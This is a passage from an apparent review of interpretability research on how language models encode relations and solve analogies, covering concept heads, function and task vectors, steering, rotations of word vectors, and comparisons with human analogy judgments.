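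They also took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and patched them into a prompt that asked for a different word in Japanese to be translated into Chinese. The model answered with the Chinese word for "child". The concept heads therefore carry a meaning that the model can express in more than one language. (The heads behind function vectors, which carry the task, changed the output language and left the meaning alone.)

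### Arithmetic with the concept lens

The weights that determine what an attention head copies form two matrices, V for reading and O for writing. Their product OV describes what the head would copy from any activation. In the study that supplies the Athens example, Feucht and colleagues added up these products for the 80 strongest concept heads:

L = Σ O_h V_h

Multiplying an activation by L, called the concept lens, mainly keeps what the concept heads would copy. A token lens, built from the 80 strongest token heads, does the same for a word's written form. Each lens sums over heads from different layers, so the model never computes exactly these products.

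To test the lenses, they gave Llama-2-7b one word at a time after a fixed phrase, as in "She travelled to Athens", and took the activation at the word's last token. They then checked, for example, whether L(Beijing) was the nearest neighbour of L(Athens) − L(Greece) + L(China). Accuracy was 80 per cent with the concept lens and 47 per cent with the raw activations. On capitals, the arithmetic did as well as the model itself when prompted with five examples. A lens made from all the model's heads was less accurate than the concept lens.

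Which lens works depends on the relation:

| Relation | Example | Lens that works |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Athens, Greece | Concept |
| Family words | uncle, aunt | Concept |
| Present participles | code, coding | Token |
| Plural verbs | search, searches | Token |
| Plural nouns | cow, cows | Either |

The results for plurals make sense because "cows" both means more than one cow and has an extra "s", while "searches" differs from "search" mostly in agreeing with its subject. The division isn't perfect, because neither lens beat the sum of all heads on adverbs, comparatives or superlatives.

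The useful information takes up a small part of the space. Feucht and colleagues could reduce the lenses from 4,096 dimensions to 256 without losing accuracy.

The 80 per cent is not directly comparable with the word2vec results. Allowing the input words as answers made the test harder, and many of the errors were input words. But taking candidates only from the task's own word list made it much easier. For well-known capitals that list has a few dozen words, whereas Linzen searched a whole vocabulary.

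### Relations that no offset can represent

Some relations would defeat the rule even with perfect vectors. Take "opposite", and suppose that one offset v represents it:

hot + v = cold

cold + v = hot

Substituting the first equation into the second gives hot + 2v = hot, so v = 0 and "hot" and "cold" have the same vector. Allowing for errors doesn't help much, because if each step misses its target by at most e, the offset v can be no longer than e.

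The same proof covers every symmetric relation, such as "is married to". Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019) note in *RotatE* that when a system learns offsets from databases of facts, training shrinks the offset for a symmetric relation to zero, which pulls the related items together.

The problem may not show up in a list of opposites if every pair goes from a word to its negated form, as in "likely" to "unlikely" and "possible" to "impossible". An offset can then represent "make negative", because it never has to map the negated word back to the original. Pairs such as "hot" and "cold" or "wish" and "regret" have no such order.

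The arithmetic fails on many-to-one relations for a similar reason. If Chicago + v = Illinois and Springfield + v = Illinois, then Chicago and Springfield must have the same vector. In practice, the arithmetic can still get from cities to states if cities in the same state have similar vectors. In Linzen's test, it was 69 per cent accurate from American cities to their states but only 17 per cent accurate from states to cities, where the sum has to pick out one of many cities. The problem is worse for the relation between a word and its first letter, since "rabbit" and "remember" would need the same vector. Feucht and colleagues found that the arithmetic failed on this task too.

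### Relations as rotations

Rotating a vector by a half turn twice returns it to where it started, unlike adding an offset twice. Sun and colleagues therefore proposed RotatE, a system that represents relations as rotations. It groups the numbers in a vector into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and gives every relation an angle for each plane. For a symmetric relation, such as "is the opposite of", every angle is either 0 or 180 degrees. "Hot" could be (1, 2) in one plane and "cold" (−1, −2), while the planes with an angle of zero hold what the two words share, such as being about temperature.

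Rotations can also represent inverse relations, by turning the other way, and chains of relations, by adding the angles. But they don't help with many-to-one relations. A rotation keeps different points different, so it can't map both Chicago and Springfield to Illinois. Mapping both to the same point takes a more general matrix, which can remove the dimensions in which the two cities differ.

RotatE learns its vectors to fit this scheme, so its success doesn't tell us how language models store relations. Ethayarajh (2019), in *Rotate King to get Queen*, tried rotations on existing GloVe vectors. For each relation, Ethayarajh computed the average offset, added it to 2,000 random words, and found the rotation (possibly with a reflection) and the general matrix that best reproduced the result. These are the percentages of words that each method mapped to the right answer:

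| Relation | Offset | Rotation | General matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 51.7 | 62.1 | 58.6 |
| Plural verbs | 80.0 | 90.0 | 73.3 |
| Country to currency | 26.7 | 30.0 | 46.7 |
| City to state | 92.6 | 52.9 | 89.7 |
| Average of 14 relations | 78.2 | 76.1 | 79.8 |

The gain on opposites is only three pairs, from 15 correct out of 29 to 18. It resembles what the proof would predict, but the proof doesn't apply to this list, which runs only from plain words to negative ones. The results show that high accuracy with an offset doesn't rule out other descriptions of the same relation, but they can't establish that the vectors were rotational to begin with, because each rotation imitates an offset.

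*Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (Freenor and Alvarez, 2025) applied the idea to whole sentences. It studied negation, conditionals and politeness in seven languages, using three models that turn a sentence into a single vector. The method rotates each original sentence's vector to a common reference point, averages the changes measured from that point, and rotates the average back to a new sentence's vector. For negation, the predicted vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.788 with the true vectors.

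This is weak evidence for rotations, because a simpler method that averages the differences did about as well, with scores of 0.84 and 0.83 on one English dataset. A single rotation for all sentences did much worse across languages, at 0.25 to 0.62. A sentence and its negation also share most of their words, so their vectors may be fairly close before any method is applied. The best evidence for a rotation in a language model is still the circle of weekdays, where the offsets cancel out.

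### Whether people's analogies form parallelograms

The parallelogram rule began as a theory of human reasoning, and psychologists have since tested it with modern word vectors. In *Parallelograms revisited* (2020), Peterson, Chen and Griffiths collected about 30 human answers to each of several hundred analogies. They compared the parallelogram rule with a cruder rule that ignores A and B and ranks words by their similarity to C. When the two rules ranked an answer differently, the cruder rule ranked it higher 56.76 per cent of the time with GloVe and 53.92 per cent with word2vec. The parallelogram rule did relatively well only on people's most common answers.

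Liu, Marjieh and colleagues offer another explanation in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (March 2026), which is that people recognise good analogies but often fail to produce them. Six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 846 of the same problems 40 times each. Then 390 people used a seven-point scale to rate how similar the relation between C and D was to the relation between A and B in completed analogies.

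People rated the answers of five of the six models higher than human answers, though the largest difference was only 0.18 points. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to", for instance, models answered "shock", which scored 6.38, while the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62. The models' advantage was larger on problems where their answers fitted the parallelogram in GloVe better than people's did (a standardised coefficient of about 0.2). Greater similarity to C slightly reduced the advantage.

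The models' advantage came mostly from people's weaker answers. Human answers varied more. The most common one made up 64 per cent of the total, compared with 85 per cent for the models. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model was significantly better than people, and two were slightly worse. Answers that fit the parallelogram better still tended to get higher ratings.

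This is a reasonable reply to Peterson and colleagues about judging analogies, but it is less convincing about producing them. Similarity to C still gave the models' answers a better average rank than the parallelogram did, and models aren't rushed or tired, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that average rank depends heavily on a few bad misses, with 1 per cent of human answers accounting for half of the parallelogram's average. They also adjusted the GloVe vectors to form better parallelograms, which raised the share of human answers that the rule predicted exactly from 4.8 to 9.8 per cent, and the correlation with ratings from 0.16 to 0.24. Most of the variation in the ratings remained unexplained.

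*Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) found that people's ratings of how similar two relations are can depend on which word pair they see first. People who saw "angry : smile" and then "exhausted : run" rated the relations as fairly similar, at 4.76 out of 7. In the opposite order, the rating was 2.36. The first pair seems to determine which relation people look for. Those who start with anger may think of smiling as something angry people avoid, and exhausted people likewise avoid running. Those who start with exhaustion may think of running as its cause, but smiling doesn't cause anger. The cosine between two fixed offsets is the same in either order, so better vectors can't account for this difference either.

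### What a parallelogram shows about a language model

When the arithmetic works without excluding the inputs, related words differ in roughly the same way across many pairs, at least in some part of the activation space. For capitals in Llama-2-7b, this is good evidence that the activations contain the relation in a simple form that researchers can extract. It doesn't show that the model uses the offset. The researchers ran the model on "Athens", "Greece" and "China" separately and did the subtraction and addition themselves, so the model never processed an analogy.

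Two other results count against the idea that models generally solve analogies this way. Liu and colleagues found that parallelograms inside the four open models they had tested predicted human ratings much less well than the parallelograms in GloVe. The coefficients were between 0.03 and 0.09, compared with 0.19 for GloVe, and were even lower when the models read the words as part of the analogy. A model can therefore give answers that form parallelograms in GloVe without having equally clear parallelograms in its own activations.

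Antonyms show more directly that, for at least one relation, Llama-2-7b must do something other than add a fixed vector to the word's representation. No single offset can take "hot" to "cold" and "cold" back to "hot", yet the model can produce antonyms from examples. It gets worse at this without its concept heads, so it uses information about meaning to do the task.

To find out whether the model adds an offset for capitals, researchers would have to intervene while it reads the Athens sentence. If the model uses the offset from Athens to Greece, removing it from the activations should make "China" less likely, and replacing it with the offset from Athens to Europe should change the answer to "Asia".

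## Transformations as vectors and operators a model can reuse

Besides offsets, which can't represent antonyms, researchers have looked for two other kinds of stored transformation, and both can handle this case:

- A linear operator is a matrix W and a constant vector b that turn an item's activation x into Wx + b. If "hot" is (1, 2) and "cold" is (1, −2), a matrix that flips the sign of the second number takes each word to the other.
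- A task vector or function vector doesn't produce the answer by itself. When it is present at the last token of a prompt, it triggers an operation that the later layers carry out, much as a function's name does in a computer program.

### Linear operators for single relations

In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", a model has to get from the musician to "trumpet". Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a linear operator could replace this step. Let s be the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and o the last-layer activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". The layers in between compute a complicated function F that turns s into o. Close to a known example s₀, a smooth function is nearly a straight line:

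F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. Multiplying out gives an operator with W = J and b = F(s₀) − J s₀. For example, if s and o were single numbers, with F(2) = 5 and a slope of 3 at that point, then W = 3 and b = 5 − 3 × 2 = −1, so the operator would map 2.1 to 5.3.

An approximation made at Miles Davis may be useless for other musicians, so Hernandez and colleagues tested whether it generalizes. They averaged W and b over eight examples of a relation and scaled W up because the estimated slopes were too small. Then they applied the resulting operator to new subjects and counted how often its top answer matched the model's.

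They did this for 47 relations, using only facts that the model knew. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the operators matched more than 60 per cent of the answers for almost half of the relations. An offset without the matrix did worse.

Linear methods worked poorly on other relations. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched more than 6 per cent of these answers. The worst cases were mostly relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many such names for the model to encode them linearly in one layer.

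To test whether the model uses what the operator describes, they ran it backwards. The guitarist Cat Stevens supplies an activation o′ that leads to "guitar". The change that Miles Davis's activation needs is then

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

In practice they used an approximate inverse that ignores directions in which W has little effect. For selected relations, adding Δs changed the answer about as reliably as replacing the whole activation with Cat Stevens's.

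The operators could also recover facts that the model failed to output. If a prompt states twice that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J will almost always complete a third statement with "Oslo". Across nearly 12,000 such prompts, the model's top answer was true in 2 per cent of cases, while the operator, applied where the subject was last mentioned, ranked the true answer first in 54 per cent.

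For many relations, then, the path from subject to answer is roughly linear. But W summarises the work of many layers, so the model need not store it anywhere. Unlike the Athens sentence, the prompts also named the relation, in words such as "plays the".

### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model compresses the examples in a prompt into one vector and uses that vector to process the new item. One of their prompts is "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model continues with "Yellow". Because the activation at the last arrow might contain information about corn as well as the task, they replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, "Plum", and took the activation at the last arrow in a middle layer. They then patched this task vector into a run whose entire prompt was "Corn →".

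Across 18 tasks, the models given the vector kept around 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they had with examples, compared with only 10 to 20 per cent without the vector.

Hendel and colleagues also gave a model examples of one task and patched in the vector for another. When the examples showed how to pick the last item of a list and the vector was for picking the first, the model picked the first item 78 per cent of the time.

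All the tasks were simple and had one-token answers. Patching also replaces the whole activation, so it doesn't show which parts of the network produced the task information.

### Extracting a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced this information to a small set of attention heads. For antonyms in GPT-J, the procedure is as follows:

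1. Take 100 prompts that each list ten pairs of antonyms and end with a new word, using only prompts that the model answers correctly. Record every head's output at the last token and average it over the prompts.
2. Make a second set of prompts in which the answers are in random order, so that the examples no longer show any relation.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. Measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
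4. Repeat this for every head, with 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks, and average the results.
5. Take the ten heads with the highest averages and add up their outputs from step 1.

The rise in step 3 is the causal indirect effect (CIE) of a head a on a shuffled prompt p:

CIE(a, p) = P(y | p, a := ā) − P(y | p)

Here y is the right answer and ā is the head's average output on the correct prompts for that task. Step 4 gives the average indirect effect (AIE), where T is the set of tasks and Pₜ the set of shuffled prompts for task t:

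AIE(a) = (1/|T|) Σₜ (1/|Pₜ|) Σₚ CIE(a, p)

Suppose a head raises the probability of the right answer from 0.05 to 0.25 on one prompt and from 0.10 to 0.14 on another. Its indirect effects are 0.20 and 0.04, which average 0.12.

Each task's function vector comes from the same ten of GPT-J's 448 attention heads. The vectors differ because these heads' average outputs differ between tasks. At the last token, the heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples.

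Todd and colleagues then added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the network. With no examples in the prompt, accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent for GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent for Llama 2 70B. They counted only items that the model got right with ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary text. GPT-J almost never completed 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' with an antonym of x, but with the antonym vector it did so 67.7 per cent of the time.

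Antonyms already suggest that a function vector isn't an offset between words. The function vector's effect also almost disappears in late layers, where an offset that turned one word into another should still work. Todd and colleagues built vectors to imitate a function vector by raising the scores of the same words. When they matched the scores of the entire vocabulary, the imitation vector for capitals was only 29.0 per cent accurate, compared with 83.2 per cent for the function vector.

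Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found something similar with a simpler kind of vector, the difference between average activations with and without examples. Even vectors that steered with over 90 per cent accuracy gave mostly meaningless words when passed through the unembedding. For capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, steering reached 88 per cent accuracy, but the logit lens, applied to the model without steering, had the right word among its top ten in at most 5.6 per cent of cases. Scoring may explain part of this gap, because steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens was scored on the answer's first token.

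### Adding function vectors together

If function vectors stand for operations, it may be possible to combine them. Todd and colleagues applied the parallelogram rule to tasks instead of words. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item, another to give its capital, and a third to copy the last item. The vector for "capital of the last item", which should produce "Paris", is then

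last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy

The results for GPT-J, as percentages of correct answers, were uneven:

| Task on the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| First letter, capitalised | 75 | 76 | 95 |
| Past tense | 89 | 18 | 29 |
| French translation | 45 | 16 | 6 |

For capitals, the combined vector did better than a prompt with ten examples. Todd and colleagues suggest that choosing a word from a list and transforming it may rely on separate mechanisms, which would make the two easy to combine, but this doesn't explain why the combined vector fails for French.

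*Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) adds vectors trained on two separate tasks so that a model performs both, such as finding an English word's antonym and translating it into French. The sums were competitive on combined tasks, though vectors trained directly on those tasks did better. The sum of two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't specify which operation comes first. Order can change the result. For example, doubling 3 and then adding one gives 7, while adding one and then doubling gives 8.

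### Tasks that a single vector cannot carry

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more basic failure. Llama 7B had to perform a task mixed with its reverse, turning "a" into "A" and "B" into "b". It was always right when it had ten examples. With a task vector, its accuracy was 91 per cent from lower to upper case and 99 per cent from upper to lower, but only 55 per cent when the two were mixed. In the mixed task, it usually produced the right letter but guessed the case.

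One explanation is that a task vector works like a single example, formed by blending the examples in the prompt. In a simplified transformer without the softmax, learning from one example (x, y) amounts to using the matrix W = y xᵀ, up to a constant. Every output of this matrix is a multiple of y. A two-way task requires both Wx = y and Wy = x. The second equation makes x a multiple of y, and the two together leave only y = x or y = −x. One vector can therefore copy an item or reverse its sign, but it can't swap two arbitrary items.

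The vector did work for copying, with 98 per cent accuracy, and for antonyms, with 73 per cent compared with 83 per cent when the model was given examples. Dong and colleagues treat antonyms as the case y = −x, which requires the activations of "happy" and "sad" to be roughly opposite. The accuracy figures can't establish that. The translation results are also less clear than those for letters. On mixed English and French, the model got only 54 per cent right even with examples, and 35 per cent with the vector.

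Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, trace the problem to the fact that a fixed vector makes the same change whatever the input. They start from an exact equation for what examples do to an attention head's output u:

u = w u′ + b

Here u′ is what the head would output if it couldn't attend to the examples, w is the share of its attention that goes to the rest of the prompt, and b is what it copies from the examples. If a head gives 60 per cent of its attention to the examples, w is 0.4. Adding a vector can reproduce b, but not the shrinking of u′, which depends on the new item.

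Xiong and colleagues average w and b over many prompts and reuse both on prompts without examples. The equation is exact for each prompt, but the averages are an approximation. On eight tasks, from translation to mathematics problems, the method performed best overall among those they compared. The layers and positions that mattered varied by task, so extracting one vector from a fixed place will miss some of what the examples contribute.

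### Heads that drive the answer and heads that encode the relation

Because function vectors work in text that looks nothing like the original prompts, researchers often took them to represent the relation itself. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this with larger changes of format. They used seven relations:

- a word and its antonym;
- a word and its synonym;
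- a thing and its category;
- a cause and its effect;
- a word and its translation;
- a verb and its past tense;
- a noun and its plural.

Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. Each of the 21 combinations of relation and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

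They found the function-vector heads by patching, as Todd and colleagues had, but averaged the effects over all the formats. To find heads that encode a relation in the same way across formats, they used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. It compares two tables. One contains the cosine similarity between a head's outputs for every pair of prompts. The other has a 1 for each pair that shares a relation, whatever the format, and a 0 for every other pair. The head's score is the rank correlation between them:

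RSA(a) = ρ(similarities, shared relation)

For example, an open-ended and a multiple-choice prompt for both antonyms and plurals make four prompts, which form six pairs. Two of the pairs share a relation, and two others share a format. If a head's outputs have a cosine of 0.9 for the pairs that share a relation and 0.1 for the other four, the score is 1. If the cosine is 0.9 for the pairs that share a format and 0.1 for the rest, the score is −0.5.

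Adding up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a concept vector. These heads were in similar layers to the function-vector heads, but they were almost all different heads. The table shows how many heads the two rankings had in common:

| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

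The separation is clear at the top of the rankings but weaker further down. In the smaller Llama, the two sets of 100 heads share 28, whereas two random sets of 100 from its 1,024 heads would share about ten.

Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. They still grouped by format when the model had to answer with a word instead of a letter, so the letter answers don't explain the difference. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, though they kept some information about format. Grouping by relation is partly built in, because Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads for this property, so steering is a more independent test.

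### Steering "salty" across formats

For the steering test, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mix two tasks. Some of the examples give antonyms, others give French translations, and the prompt ends with a new word, such as "salty". Left alone, Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49 per cent to the first piece of the French translation and only 2 per cent to "sweet". They then added antonym vectors from each of the three formats. These are the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points:

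| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French, open-ended | "su" (+31), "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts carried over the language as well as the relation. The one from multiple-choice prompts mainly carried over the bracket that comes before an answer letter. The concept vector favoured "sweet" every time. When the prompts contained Spanish antonyms instead, concept vectors from English prompts made the Spanish answer more likely, so they don't seem to specify a language.

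Function vectors generally had larger effects when the format stayed the same, while concept vectors had smaller but steadier effects when it changed. Concept vectors did almost nothing in prompts without examples. They seem to strengthen a relation that is already in the prompt, whereas a function vector can introduce one. The "salty" case is also favourable because Opiełka and colleagues used antonym prompts to choose the number of heads and the steering strength. That strength was 10 or 15 times the vector's natural size.

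### Which heads hold the concept?

If a representation has to affect the answer, function-vector heads fit that definition better than concept heads. Opiełka and colleagues checked whether they had missed the concept heads because they had patched only within one format. In Llama 3.1 70B, they patched activations from one format into another, for all six combinations. The top five heads still included function-vector heads and never a concept head. However, the largest effect on multiple-choice prompts was only 0.02, so the evidence is good for open-ended questions but weak for multiple choice.

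The right angles between function vectors may also matter less than they appear to. Nadaf moved vectors between eight wordings of each task and found that the cosine between two vectors barely predicted whether one would work in place of the other. Antonym vectors in Llama 3.1 8B were 73.8 per cent accurate in their own wording and 74.4 per cent in others. Two vectors can evidently differ in direction and still trigger the same operation. But none of Nadaf's wordings were multiple choice, and the vectors weren't sums of selected heads, so this doesn't refute the finding about format.

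The argument for the concept heads is that a concept of "opposite" should be the same in a quiz and in a sentence. By this standard, a function vector represents something narrower, such as "give the antonym as a lettered option". An earlier study, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), found that concept vectors could encode the right relation even when the model gave a wrong answer, so some errors may come from applying the relation rather than identifying it. The same study found no stable vector for "previous" or "next", whose representations depended on the kind of list or on whether the items were words or letters.

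Neither set of heads meets all the criteria for a representation, because the function-vector heads vary with the format and the model may not use the concept heads. Steering shows that later layers can respond to a concept vector when researchers amplify it, but not that they rely on it in normal operation.

Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations. The concept heads might detect the relation while the function-vector heads carry it out, or the concept heads might be a backup that the model rarely needs. Switching off all the concept heads together would help distinguish these explanations. If the function-vector heads rely on the concept heads to detect the relation, the function vector should change or disappear. Patching one head at a time can't settle this, because several heads may carry the same information.

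The abstract relation may also be represented outside attention heads. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes 'The opposite of "small" is' in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, the model used many of the same features for smallness and for antonyms. Together these activated features for largeness, and language-specific features then helped select the word. When the researchers replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the prompt's original language. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", it gave the word for "cold".

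Here the model shares a single antonym operation across languages and uses it to produce the answer. Opiełka and colleagues didn't find this combination in attention heads, but they didn't search MLPs, where the features in these graphs come from. Lindsey and colleagues changed only the language of the question. A multiple-choice version would be a harder test of whether the same antonym features still drive the answer.

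## Analogies that match whole structures of relations

Producing an antonym takes a single operation, but solving an analogy takes several steps. For the Athens sentence, a model has to:

1. encode what Athens, Greece and Beijing are;
2. extract the relation between Athens and Greece;
3. map Beijing onto Athens, so that it plays the same role;
4. apply the relation to Beijing to get China.

Mapping is easy here because word order shows which terms correspond. It is harder when people compare the atom to the solar system, because they have to work out that the nucleus corresponds to the sun. According to Gentner's structure-mapping theory, people prefer matches that preserve a connected system of relations. Researchers have used four-term analogies to look for extraction and application in language models, and pairs of stories to look for mapping.

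### Which words the answer depends on

Lee and colleagues studied four-term analogies in three open models, Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. After removing analogies whose facts a model didn't know, they had 1,733 to 2,600 left per model. The models solved 43 to 57 per cent of these. They also left out analogies that a model could answer without the first pair, and used 500 successes and 500 failures per model.

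They first used attention knockout, which stops one token from attending to another. In the prompt "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", the model produces its answer at the final "to". They blocked that token from attending to one earlier item at a time, each time in about a fifth of the layers.

Blocking "Persuasion" made little difference, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" did much more damage, mainly in the middle and upper layers. This makes sense because the activation at "Jane Austen" can already contain information the model has computed about Austen and *Persuasion*, so the final token doesn't need to attend to "Persuasion" itself.

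In the failures, blocking the link word "as" also changed the output a lot, mostly when done in the early and middle layers. But Lee and colleagues counted any change in the text of a failed answer, even from one wrong name to another, so the result shows that "as" influences wrong answers but doesn't establish that it causes them.

### Reading the relation with Patchscopes

To find out what the activations at these words contain, Lee and colleagues used Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), a method that uses the model itself to describe an activation. Researchers copy the activation into a placeholder, x, in a second prompt and let the model continue the text.

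The second prompt determines what kind of information the model describes. For attributes, the prompt listed descriptions such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor" and ended with x. Lee and colleagues counted attributes as present if the model's description of x mentioned something that also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the item. For relations, the prompt gave examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of" and ended with "The Sign of Four is to x". When they replaced x with the activation at "Arthur Conan Doyle" from an analogy about authors, the model wrote "author of".

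Attributes were readable at the second and third items up to the middle and upper layers, whether or not the model solved the analogy. Relations were readable much less often when it failed. So in these failures, the models usually represented the attributes of Jane Austen and *1984* but often not the relation.

The readout of relations has a weakness, because the second prompt names the other half of the pair. Even if the activation only identifies Conan Doyle, the model can work out "author of" from the words "The Sign of Four is to" in the prompt. Powerful probes have a similar problem, since they may compute the property they are supposed to detect. This weakness doesn't easily explain why relations were harder to read in the failures, although the failures may have involved more obscure pairs.

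### Having a relation without applying it

If a model fails only because it can't extract the relation, giving it a first pair that has worked before should help. Lee and colleagues tested this with three relations, "author of", "composer of" and "official language of". They took the first pair from a solved analogy and put it into a failed one with the same relation. This corrected up to 38.4 per cent of the failures.

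For the failures that remained, they copied the activation at the second item ("Jane Austen") to the link word "as", which gives later tokens another place to read it from. This corrected up to 38.1 per cent of them. The table shows the percentage of failures corrected:

| Change | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New first pair | 32.3 | 38.4 | 35.6 |
| Patching, of those remaining | 25.9 | 38.1 | 30.5 |
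| Both together | 49.8 | 61.9 | 55.3 |

In Gemma, for example, a new first pair corrected about 38 of 100 failures. Patching corrected 38.1 per cent of the other 62, or roughly 24 more.

Lee and colleagues conclude that applying a relation is as much of a bottleneck as extracting it. The patching results suggest that the second item often contains useful information that doesn't reach the answer. However, Lee and colleagues tried many combinations of source and target layers and reported the best one. A model with 40 layers has 1,600 combinations, so some of the gain may be luck. Patching in the second item of an unrelated pair would show whether the gain depends on the relation, or whether almost any disturbance at "as" can change a wrong answer.

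They contrast the models with people, who mostly struggle to find the relation but can apply it fairly easily once they have it. They didn't test people on these analogies, and took the claim from a study by Kubricht, Lu and Holyoak of spontaneous transfer, in which people have to notice for themselves that an earlier situation is relevant. But a sentence of the form "A is to B as C is to" already tells the reader that there is an analogy.

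### Matching one story to another

Missing a train but running into a dear friend is a bit like getting injured but coming back stronger. The two situations share almost no words, but in both something good comes out of a misfortune. Lee and colleagues tested models on 360 questions about stories like these. A model read a source story and chose between an analogous target story and a distractor that shared many nouns with the source. It answered each question twice, with the options in both orders, and had to be right both times, so random guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. Chat versions of Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 scored 42, 55 and 61 per cent.

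Linear probes on Qwen's attention heads distinguished source–target pairs from source–distractor pairs with an average accuracy of 82.9 per cent in layers 20 to 30. This is weak evidence that the model represents the analogy, because the distractors were chosen because they share nouns with the source, and a probe that only detects repeated nouns would also do well.

The Mutual Alignment Score (MAS) is more informative. It compares the activations of every token in one story with those of every token in the other, at the same layer. Two tokens are a mutual best match if each is the other's most similar token by cosine. If the stories have m and n tokens, then

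MAS = (number of mutual best matches) / min(m, n)

Suppose the source has only the tokens "water" and "house", and the target has "air" and "lungs". The cosines are:

| | air | lungs |
|---|---|---|
| water | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| house | 0.4 | 0.7 |

"Water" and "air" prefer each other, and so do "house" and "lungs", so the MAS is 2/2 = 1. If the cosine between "house" and "air" were 0.75, "house" would prefer "air", but "air" would still prefer "water". Only one mutual match would remain, and the MAS would be 0.5. (Lee and colleagues did find the matches water–air and house–lungs in one pair of stories, but these cosines are invented.)

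When the models answered correctly, the source aligned better with the target than with the distractor, most strongly in the middle layers. When they answered wrongly, it aligned better with the distractor in most layers. Shared nouns should favour the distractor, so they can't explain the result for correct answers. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) also found that alignment between analogous items develops across the layers of Gemma and Llama models.

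The score is still only correlated with correct answers. Some target stories may be closer to their sources in meaning, which would raise the MAS and also make the question easier. And because the score matches tokens one at a time, it doesn't directly measure the correspondence between relations that Gentner's theory is about, such as whether water is related to the house as air is to the lungs. To show that models use the alignment, researchers would have to disrupt it and see whether the answers change.

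### Three kinds of head for an abstract pattern

Researchers have a more detailed account of how models complete much simpler patterns. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models sequences that follow the rule ABA or ABB. One prompt has three lines:

- iac, ilege, iac
- ptest, yi, ptest
- ks, ixe,

The right continuation is "ks". (The actual prompts separate the tokens with carets.) Because the tokens are arbitrary, a model can't rely on having seen these sequences before. It has to identify which items are the same and apply that pattern to new ones. Llama 3.1 70B was right 95 per cent of the time when given two examples.

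Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head do this in sequence:

1. At the second "iac", a symbol abstraction head attends to the first "iac", because the two tokens match. It copies information about that token's position in its line instead of its identity. The result works as a variable, A, meaning roughly "same as the first item". In an ABB line, the head would attend to the second item and produce B.
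2. At the end of the prompt, symbolic induction heads attend to the last item of each completed line, find A both times, and predict that A comes next.
3. Retrieval heads use A as a pointer to the first item of the last line, "ks", and copy that token to the output.

To find these heads, Yang and colleagues patched activations between pairs of prompts. The second prompt for this example follows the rule ABB:

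- ilege, iac, iac
- yi, ptest, ptest
- ixe, ks,

Both prompts have the same last items in their completed lines and the same answer, "ks". They differ in whether these items have the role A or B. If a head's output encodes that role, copying it from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt should make the model treat "iac" and "ptest" as B, and so favour "ixe". A head that carries only the tokens or the answer would not have this effect, since "ixe" is not the answer to either prompt.

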